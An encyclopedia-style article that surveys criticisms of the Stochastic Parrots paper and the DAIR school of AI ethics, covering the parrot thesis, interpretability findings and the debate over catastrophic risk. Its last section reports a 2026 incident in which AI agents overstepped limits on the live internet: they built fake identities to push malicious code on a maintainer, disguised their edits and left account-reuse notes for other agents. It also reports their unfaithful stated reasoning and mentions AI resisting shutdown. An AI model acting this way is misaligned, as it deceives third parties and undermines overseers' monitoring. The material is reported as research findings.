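# Criticisms of the Stochastic Parrots and DAIR School of AI Ethics

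## What the school holds and why it drew critics

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) is a paper about the risks of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its authors are Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, linguists at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, computer scientists who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru and Mitchell both lost their jobs at Google in the dispute over the paper. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and a loose school of AI ethics grew up around the paper and the institute. It includes the four authors, DAIR's staff and close collaborators such as the sociologist Alex Hanna and the philosopher Émile Torres. "School" is a convenient label for people who have no formal membership and do not agree on everything.

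AI ethics is the research community concerned mainly with present harms, such as bias, poor labour conditions, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. AI safety, a neighbouring community, is concerned mainly with loss of control over AI systems, catastrophic misuse and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future). The two communities study many of the same systems and have argued for years over which problems deserve attention first. Much of the criticism of the school, though by no means all, comes from the AI safety community.

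### The 2021 paper

A language model is a program that predicts text. To train one, developers take an enormous body of writing, hide a word or piece of a word (a "token"), and have the model assign a probability to every candidate for the gap. They then adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the hidden token more probable. They repeat this an enormous number of times, and nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the right answers. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Chatbot makers now further train the model on people's ratings of its answers, a step that became standard only after the paper appeared.

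"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" raised concerns about the growing size of language models and their training data. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes, and Google's Switch-C reached 1.6 trillion parameters a year later.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a passage on why readers find a language model's output meaningful. Bender and colleagues argue that a language pairs form (the observable side, such as the spelling and order of words) with meaning, and that the training text contains only form. Bender and Alexander Koller had already made that case in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. Readers supply the missing meaning by imagining who wrote a sentence and what that person wanted to convey, and they do so by reflex, even when nobody wanted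 to convey anything. Bender and colleagues conclude that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) Most of the later argument has been about this claim, the parrot thesis.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited work by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for an average person. That procedure was an extreme case because it included an automated search through many model designs. A single training run of the basic BERT model took about as much energy as a flight across America. The paper's larger complaint was about fairness. It asked whether people in the Maldives or Sudan should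 suffer the climate effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that a dataset's size does not make it diverse. GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can make a dataset even less diverse. The makers of one large corpus threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", most of them to do with sex, and so also threw out pages that gay and transgender people had written about themselves. Nobody could check such collections properly, because they had grown too large to document after the fact. The paper called this "documentation debt" and proposed collecting only as much text as a project can document.

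Models trained on this material pick up its prejudices. Earlier researchers had found, for instance, that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. The models' fluency makes errors and prejudices harder to spot. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". The authors also expected extremists to use models to fill recruitment forums with fake sympathisers, and they warned that users could extract personal information from a model's training data. They worried, too, that researchers were wasting time trying to beat tests of language understanding with systems that, in the authors' view, passed by exploiting accidental cues.

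"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asked researchers to weigh the costs before building a system, to involve the people it might hurt, and to take special care with anything that imitates a human being, but it did not ask for a ban.

### The dispute at Google

In late November 2020 a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Gebru's manager then read her a list of objections, which he had been told not to send her. She replied with six pages headed "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", and then offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the work and how, and set up a more open process. Otherwise she would leave after making sure that her team could cope. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing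 list for women in Google's AI lab, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and dismissing its diversity programmes. Kacholia replied on 2 December that Google could not accept the terms, that Gebru's employment should end sooner than she had proposed, and that parts of the mailing-list message were inappropriate for a manager.

Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces Gebru's message to the list and a message to staff from Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's research. Dean wrote that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline, when the rules required two weeks, and that it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had alerted the public-relations and policy staff before the writing began and had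 sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. She wrote that her manager's manager then ordered her to retract the paper, and that she was not allowed to know who had written the criticisms of it.

The two versions conflict less than the headlines suggested. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google chose the date she left. Dean's complaint about timing is weaker than it sounds, since his own email concedes that the paper was approved before submission. His complaint about scholarship is partly a matter of judgement. *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), which MIT Technology Review published after obtaining the draft, reports that it had 128 references. The draft cited several studies on smaller models and on measuring bias but argued that this work was insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his own papers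 for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

Google then suspended Mitchell in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she had run a script to collect notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. In a statement to Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021), the company said that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, and had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell saw the firing as retaliation. In a tweet quoted in Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), she wrote that firing Gebru had traumatised the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". Google also closed its inquiry into Gebru's departure in February, and Dean promised a clearer process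 for approving papers, as NDTV reported. The paper came out in March, with Mitchell's name given as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and her affiliation as "The Aether".

### DAIR, a podcast and a book

Gebru concluded that AI research needs funding from outside AI companies. In an interview with Satyanarayana (2026), *Timnit Gebru*, she still argued that funding should not come from corporations or the military, and called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy". DAIR, her attempt at an alternative, is an independent institute that works with the communities AI affects. The projects in DAIR's *The real harms of AI systems* include studies of refugees who do low-paid work preparing training data, and of companies such as Amazon that use surveillance and automated management to underpay their staff.

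Bender and Hanna, who became DAIR's director of research, took the argument to a wider audience. They host a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, where they pick apart inflated claims about AI, and in 2025 they published *The AI Con*, a book on how to resist technology companies' hype. Mitchell instead became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, an AI company.

### Four contested claims

The school's first claim, the parrot thesis, is that language models process words without understanding their meaning. Bender holds this view most firmly. She argues that any understanding in a conversation with a chatbot comes from the user.

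The second is about priorities. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), Bender and Hanna pointed to wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They wrote that these harms are the real threat, not an imagined power to wipe out humanity, and that regulators should address them first.

Gebru, Bender and Hanna also hold that talk of AI catastrophe is hype. They argue that it makes ordinary products look immensely powerful, which benefits the companies that sell them, and that it draws attention and resources away from people whom AI is already hurting. Critics call this second claim the distraction argument.

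The last claim concerns where the talk comes from. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members hold longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. In this basic form, neither idea is very controversial. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, accepts both starting points but objects to how the two movements apply them to AI. Gebru and Torres go much further. They place both in a bundle of seven movements that they call TESCREAL, and trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics.

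### The reply to the "pause" letter

All four claims came together in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper among its supporting research.

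Its authors objected. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Within days all four published a joint reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which opens by saying that the harms of "so-called AI" are real, present and the work of people and corporations. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists those harms as the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

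They agreed with some of the letter. In an extract in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they endorse watermarks and other ways to tell synthetic media from real, which they had raised in 2021. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered the debate towards imagined "powerful digital minds". They called longtermism a dangerous ideology and were unsurprised to see such a letter from an institute they described as longtermist. They demanded laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for their products' outputs. Coldewey (2023) quotes these demands at length in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*.

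These claims support each other. If a model only recombines words, a powerful digital mind is a fantasy and fear of one is hype; the hype distracts regulators from present harms; and the longtermist outlook explains why anyone would spread it. But the second claim, about present harms, would still hold if the first were refuted, because a company can underpay its data workers whether or not its model understands anything. The third, about longtermism, is more vulnerable because it relies on the parrot thesis to make the danger look imaginary.

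### The position in 2026

Neither Bender nor Gebru has retreated from her position. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for an Oxford reference work, Bender compares today's chatbots with ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. She grants that the new systems are more complex, but writes that at bottom they too are "only manipulating linguistic form". She describes AI as a parlour trick, a "con" and an ideology, and summarises the TESCREAL thesis sympathetically.

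Gebru's recent statements are mostly about power. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview after she won a Right Livelihood Award, she called the claims of existential risk overblown and said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that an industry takes control of the rules meant to restrain it. A month later, in Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she described telling reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist" and being asked how she knows. She thinks they should ask someone else, which implies that the burden of proof lies with those who predict such a machine. She also recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. By her account, he answered that climate change would not kill every human and AI could. She interprets such warnings as billionaires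 presenting themselves as the only people fit to control the technology.

Three groups criticise the school. Capabilities researchers, who build or measure more able AI systems, say that later models have refuted the parrot thesis. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded with a joke in December 2022, tweeting that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". AI safety researchers object that the school dismisses existential risk by attacking the motives and beliefs of those who warn of it, without answering their arguments. Some fellow ethics researchers share the school's concern about present harms but think that its framing is misleading or that its hostility towards opponents has damaged the cause.

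## Whether more capable models refuted the parrot thesis

People who say newer models have refuted the parrot thesis and people who say nothing could are often talking about different claims. One describes how the text is produced, by a program that picks each word by probability. Another is the octopus argument, that a system that learns from form alone cannot learn meaning. A third is a forecast that such systems will fail at new problems because they have no world model (an internal representation of the state of things, which a system uses to produce its output). The forecast has done badly. The description is still mostly right, though it explains less than it used to. The octopus argument has not been refuted, but it applies to fewer and fewer of the systems people use.

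### The octopus argument

In 2020, Bender and Koller wrote about models such as BERT and GPT-2, and about researchers who said these models "understood" text.

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it. Bender and Koller write it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent, the thing the speaker wants to get across. If I ask you to open the window, my intent concerns an actual window.
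2. To understand an expression is to work out i from e.
3. A language model's training data contains only the e's.
4. However many e's a learner sees, they cannot show it what the i's are.

If all four steps hold, a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. The first two are definitions and the third is a fact about how people trained models at the time, so the argument depends almost entirely on the fourth, which the octopus thought experiment is meant to support.

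In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. O manages small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult and asks B to build one, O can get away with vague praise because A will read sense into the reply. Then a bear chases A, who grabs sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller argue that O can no longer pass as B at this point, because it has never connected the word "bear" with a bear or "stick" with a stick.

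The story contains both the octopus argument and the forecast, and the forecast can be wrong even if the argument is right. O may give good advice about bears without knowing what "bear" refers to, if enough messages about bears have passed through the cable. The internet contains far more of these messages than A and B's chat did.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a plea for help from someone facing a bear with only sticks, and it continued, "You're not going to get away with this!" A longer prompt with cues about the kind of answer they wanted did not help. In a second appendix, they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", and it could not finish the sum. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

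Current chatbots handle both prompts easily. Their advice is to back away slowly rather than run, and to use the sticks to look bigger. Companies train these chatbots on much more than raw text, so a defender might reply that they are no longer pure language models. The claim about arithmetic still fails, because GPT-3 was a pure language model released the same year as the claim, and it could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt.

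### Looking for a world model

Good answers alone don't show how a system arrived at them, so some researchers looked inside the models. In the classic experiment, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "C4", with no board and no rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the excluded games was 0.02%.

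Li and colleagues then trained "probes", small classifiers that predict the state of the board from the network's internal activity. At one layer the best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% for the same layer of an untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, they altered the activity until the probe's prediction changed to a board with one disc flipped, and the model's choice of legal moves changed to suit the new board. At first only a fairly complex probe could find the board, but Nanda and colleagues later found it in a simpler, linear form, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and all of them learned the layout of the board.

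This refutes the strong forecast that a system trained on sequences of symbols would have no world model. It also weakens the octopus argument somewhat, because the model recovered the board, which is not part of the list of moves. But Othello is a convenient case because the moves completely determine the board, whereas conversation does not completely determine the world. The researchers also knew what an Othello board is, and they supplied the link between the network's activity and actual squares. Othello-GPT had the structure of the board but nothing to connect it to a physical one. Likewise, O could learn how "coconut" relates to thousands of other words and still be unable to pick out a coconut on a beach.

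The school can also cite evidence of shortcut learning, in which a system gets the right answers by relying on accidental patterns in the data. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that BERT scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, almost as well as untrained people, largely because words such as "not" gave away the answers. When they balanced those cues, BERT did about as well as guessing.

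More recent models have a subtler version of the problem. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets and then examined how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information. It predicted the planets' paths very accurately, but when they asked it for the forces acting on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this to having Kepler's geometry without Newton's mechanics, and notes that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens of training data. Othello models also did worse on Vafa and colleagues' test than earlier work might suggest, as they generalised according to which moves were legal next. Vafa and colleagues concluded that such models behave as if they had learned heuristics for one task that fail on others.

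A model can predict well with a poor world model, or with only the parts of one that its task requires. This is a reason not to infer understanding from test scores, but it is a much weaker point than the claim that models never have a world model.

### Planning a rhyme

Othello-GPT is a toy model, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial chatbot model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their employer, Anthropic, had released it the year before. They built an approximation of the model that was easier to interpret, made of "features" that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features affected one another. They then tested the resulting explanations by turning features up or down in the real model.

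In one prompt, the researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. One might have expected a next-word predictor to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a planned word into 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

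They found something similar with facts. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude internally went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Claude answered Sacramento. Claude also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the answer came partly from reasoning and partly from association.

Bender and Koller's second appendix was about addition. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimated along one path that the sum was near 92, determined along another that it must end in 5, and combined the two results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The sum was right, but the explanation was plausible text with little connection to how Claude had computed it, which is roughly what one would expect from the parrot thesis.

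The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, they chose to present successes, and they found planned words in about half of the poems. But one clear case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Claude still produced the couplet one token at a time, which fits the description, but "haphazardly", the word Bender and colleagues used in 2021, is wrong for a line built to reach a rhyme chosen in advance.

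The octopus argument is harder to address with this kind of evidence. The closest result comes from an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Claude used many of the same features in all three languages, and when the researchers substituted "hot" for "small" in those features, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. Claude therefore had a representation more abstract than the words of any one language. The experiment does not settle Bender and Koller's question, which is whether such a representation is connected to small things or only to the way people write about them.

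### Languages that nobody speaks

Another way to test for mere pattern-matching is to set a task in which familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues described the rules of invented languages to five models without giving examples of correct output. They collected 50 answers per model for each set of prompts. The paper reports initial results for seven of 17 sets of prompts, two of which served as controls.

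In one task, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. Some prompts then asked for an ordinary English story, and others said the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models only echoed unusual material in the prompt, both kinds of prompt should have had a similar effect. With GPT-4o, the rare pairs made up about 57% of the letter pairs in a typical invented-language story and 0.2% in a typical English one. Qwen and OLMo showed the same pattern. Llama barely used the rare pairs in either kind of story, and the difference between the two kinds was not statistically reliable.

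A second family of rules required models to add an extra verb after each real one, and all five did so at least some of the time. When the instructions stressed that the extra verb should be unrelated to the first, the verbs in each pair became less alike. In the hardest task, a translation, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Only some models got closer to it than random strings would, and a few of their answers were exactly right. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for strings from the tasks and found essentially nothing relevant.

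Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that they have refuted the "strong" parrot hypothesis, which they define as the view that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything a model does. The evidence against that view is good, though preliminary. They add that it is not evidence of human-like understanding, and that they are testing a claim people often attach to the phrase "stochastic parrot", not everything its inventors meant by it. The weakest results came from Llama, the one model they picked because it had no training beyond predicting text. Llama is also the model most like those Bender and colleagues described in 2021.

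### A proof that nobody had written

Some of the best evidence against the forecast comes from work not designed to test it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

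The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge is hard to reconcile with a forecast that such systems fail at new problems. No one could have copied the proof, because it did not exist before. The school usually explains why chatbots seem to make sense by saying that sympathetic readers supply the meaning, but that cannot explain this proof, because Lean checks proofs mechanically. Claude did not work alone, since Alpöge guided the approach. But in a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

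The proof bears much less on the octopus argument. Mathematics is far removed from that argument's examples of bears and sticks, and a mathematician can do a great deal with a symbol by knowing only how it relates to other symbols. The proof is also consistent with describing Claude as a system that chooses likely tokens, since Claude can produce a proof that way if its training has made the tokens of a correct proof likely. But the proof undermines the inference people often draw from this description, that a system which works this way can't do anything very impressive.

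### What happens after pre-training

The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks the description is out of date. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Piper objects that the description covers only pre-training, the text-prediction stage, and leaves out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and prefer accurate answers. To show the difference, Piper asked a version of GPT-2 without this later training who was president in 1880. It treated the question as an unfinished sentence and continued it with invented history about a president who resigned "under fire". Today's chatbots answer the question, and can do so in iambic pentameter if asked.

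The comparison isn't quite fair, since GPT-2 is both tiny and untuned, and Piper admits that it is a weak example. One reader commented on the article that a tuned model is still a next-token predictor, since tuning shifts the probabilities and nearly all of the model's information comes from pre-training. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander calls this a confusion of levels. He argues that at the level where an AI predicts tokens, a human brain predicts sense data, and nobody thinks that this is all there is to say about people.

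Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, partly supports both sides. Each call to a deployed model is still next-token prediction, so the reader was right about the mechanism. But later training changes the same internal numbers that hold the model's knowledge, and a product may also connect the model to tools and feed the results back in. Piper is therefore right that the pre-training objective is a poor guide to what such a system can do. The 2021 wording also needs correcting. It describes a model as combining words according to how they combined in its training text, but after a company has rewarded some answers and penalised others, the probabilities also reflect what the company wanted.

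In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), the psychologist Gary Lupyan argues that models should be judged by how they use language. Lupyan's five-year-old is a highly competent speaker but can't diagram a sentence's grammar, so Lupyan sees little sense in demanding that a model do it. Lupyan also thinks that calling models parrots insults the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT every week, because it implies they can't tell competent language from mimicry.

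That last argument is weak. Bender and colleagues predicted that people would find meaning in a model's output whether or not there was any, so the number of people who do is little evidence against them. Lupyan's remarks about later training are more interesting. Models fresh from pre-training know an enormous amount but are bad at conversation. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, they also struggled to write sentences that were grammatical but meaningless. The ability to separate grammar from sense seemed to appear after a little tuning on data with no examples of that task. This result fits Piper's point about behaviour and the reader's point about knowledge equally well.

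None of it answers Bender and Koller's definition, because using language competently is different from linking it to the world. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, therefore disputes the definition. Following the linguist Witold Mańczak, Borchmann argues that the meaning of most words lies in their relations to other words. On this view, a model can learn to use "justice" correctly by mastering its connections to "law", "fairness" and "crime", without being shown an example of justice. This account works well for "justice" but may not for "bear" and "stick". Mańczak also held that some words can't be defined by other words without circularity, and these two seem more likely than "justice" to be among them. Borchmann also says that it is irrelevant whether a model understands as a human does, but that is a reason to stop asking Bender and Koller's question, not an answer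 to it.

### Images, tools and checked answers

Many current models learn from pictures as well as text. Companies also train them on problems with checkable answers, for example by rewarding a model when a program it writes works. Neither practice refutes the octopus argument, because its third step is that the learner gets only form, and these models get more. Bender and Koller themselves wrote that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with data about the world, to the extent that the data captured what speakers intended.

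Bender and Koller's other thought experiment involves a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, without ever seeing what any of the programs do when they run. They thought it absurd to expect that model to work out a program's output. Running the code and rewarding the result supplies what they had left out. This is like letting O find out whether the catapult worked after giving advice about it.

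In May 2026 Bender accepted part of this, granting that models which combine images with text may "understand" in a thin sense. "Thin" is fair by the 2020 definition, under which full understanding means recovering what a speaker wants to convey. A model that matches "coconut" to pictures of coconuts has connected a word to something other than words, but captions teach it only a little about what speakers want to convey. Still, the concession is hard to reconcile with Bender's statement in the same year that today's chatbots are, at bottom, "only manipulating linguistic form". If this is meant to cover systems trained on images and on the results of running programs, it needs an argument other than the octopus thought experiment.

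### A description that cannot be disproved

Bender responded to the charge of refutation, also in May 2026, by saying that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis, so nobody can disprove it. Some defenders agree. *In defense of stochastic parrots* (2026) calls the phrase a near-perfect account of how models work, but also says critics should stop denying that models are useful to millions of people. This position is consistent if the phrase means only that a program chooses tokens by probability, but then no achievement in mathematics or any other field can count against it.

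The 2021 description could still be false, because it also made a claim about what happens when a model writes. Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world" or in any model of the reader's state of mind. Li and colleagues tested a similar claim on a model trained to predict Othello moves. When they flipped a disc in the model's internal representation of the board, the moves it predicted as legal changed to match, so the claim was false for that model. One could reply that "grounded" meant linked to the real world and that an internal board doesn't qualify. But that reply repeats the octopus argument, which may well be right about systems that learn from text alone but rests on premises that have to be defended.

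Bender has also gone beyond description. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in which Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Bender may have meant only that nothing in the system aims at the truth. That is at least arguable for a model that has only learned to predict text, but harder to maintain for one that its makers have rewarded for correct answers. Taken literally, the remark is a claim about reliability, and it is wrong, because training makes models better at tasks such as arithmetic, which would not happen if their correct answers were just chance.

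## The dispute over dismissing catastrophic risk

Members of the school give three main reasons for dismissing warnings of existential risk. They argue that language models understand nothing, so a takeover by one is a fantasy; that the warnings are hype and draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting; and that the people who issue the warnings got their ideas from movements with roots in eugenics. AI safety researchers object to all three arguments, most generally because only the claim about understanding has much to do with whether the danger is real.

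### Danger without understanding

Gebru's remark about "magical machine gods" and the dismissal of "powerful digital minds" in the reply to the pause letter both rely on the idea that a chatbot only strings words together, so it wants nothing and has no reason to turn against anyone.

Safety researchers answer that harm depends on what a system does. A chess program, for example, can win without understanding what a king is. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes two routes to catastrophe, neither of which obviously requires understanding in Bender and Koller's sense. The first is accident or misuse. Researchers easily repurposed a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The second is a system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Having a goal need only mean that the system keeps trying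 things until it gets a particular result. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running and acquires resources, so a very capable system might resist being switched off.

The forecast that models would fail at anything new would have blocked the second route, but it has done badly. The octopus argument doesn't block that route even if it is right. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known people to warn of existential risk, praised the octopus paper in 2020. His praise was consistent with his worry about machines that are good at pursuing the wrong objective, whether or not they know what their words refer to.

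A concrete example of the worry emerged in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

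In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

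The model had no instructions for or against deceiving anyone, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also implied that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope. AISI concedes that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, but agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

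In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Bender would presumably reject the phrase, since it implies a speaker who knows the truth. But even if she is right and Mythos 5 was only manipulating linguistic form, the maintainer still had to decide what to do about the code.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often wrote that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons. Models from other companies produced similar results. A defender of the parrot thesis could claim this as support, because what the model wrote about harm had so little effect on what it did.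 But the results are hardly reassuring, because people who supervise AI agents rely partly on the reasons the agents write down, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that bad justifications could make monitoring harder.

The school could answer that people set up this incident, just as people and corporations cause the other harms of AI. That is fair, and safety researchers can accept it, but it establishes who is to blame but not how dangerous the system is. The better answer is that a failed attack on one software project is very far from human extinction, and that AISI saw only a small number of events under unusual conditions.

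Independent reviewers also think the current danger is small. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training reassured them less, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and covered a single internal document. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions.

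This supports Gebru's view that the fears are overblown, at least for the models of July 2026. But if those models are harmless because they aren't yet capable enough, rather than because models can never understand anything, the next one might not be harmless. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November and drew on much fuller access to Anthropic's data, covers the risks of AI that speeds up AI research. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

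Samuel Bowman, then a language researcher at New York University, worried about this kind of complacency in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He warned colleagues that in fighting hype they had begun to understate what language models could do, for example by citing the failures of old, weak models as if they applied to new ones. He thought this would damage researchers' credibility and make it harder to prepare for the harms of more capable systems. Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic is a mild example of such understatement.

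### The distraction argument

Someone could accept all of this and still think public talk of catastrophe does more harm than good. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct that argument to test it. They don't attribute their version to anyone, so a member of the school might reject parts of it. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

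In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy, where they argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Politicians focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist one day.

The remaining premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does now.

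Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry. They also deny that every warning promotes AI as all-powerful, since some warnings concern fairly limited tools that might help somebody make a biological weapon.

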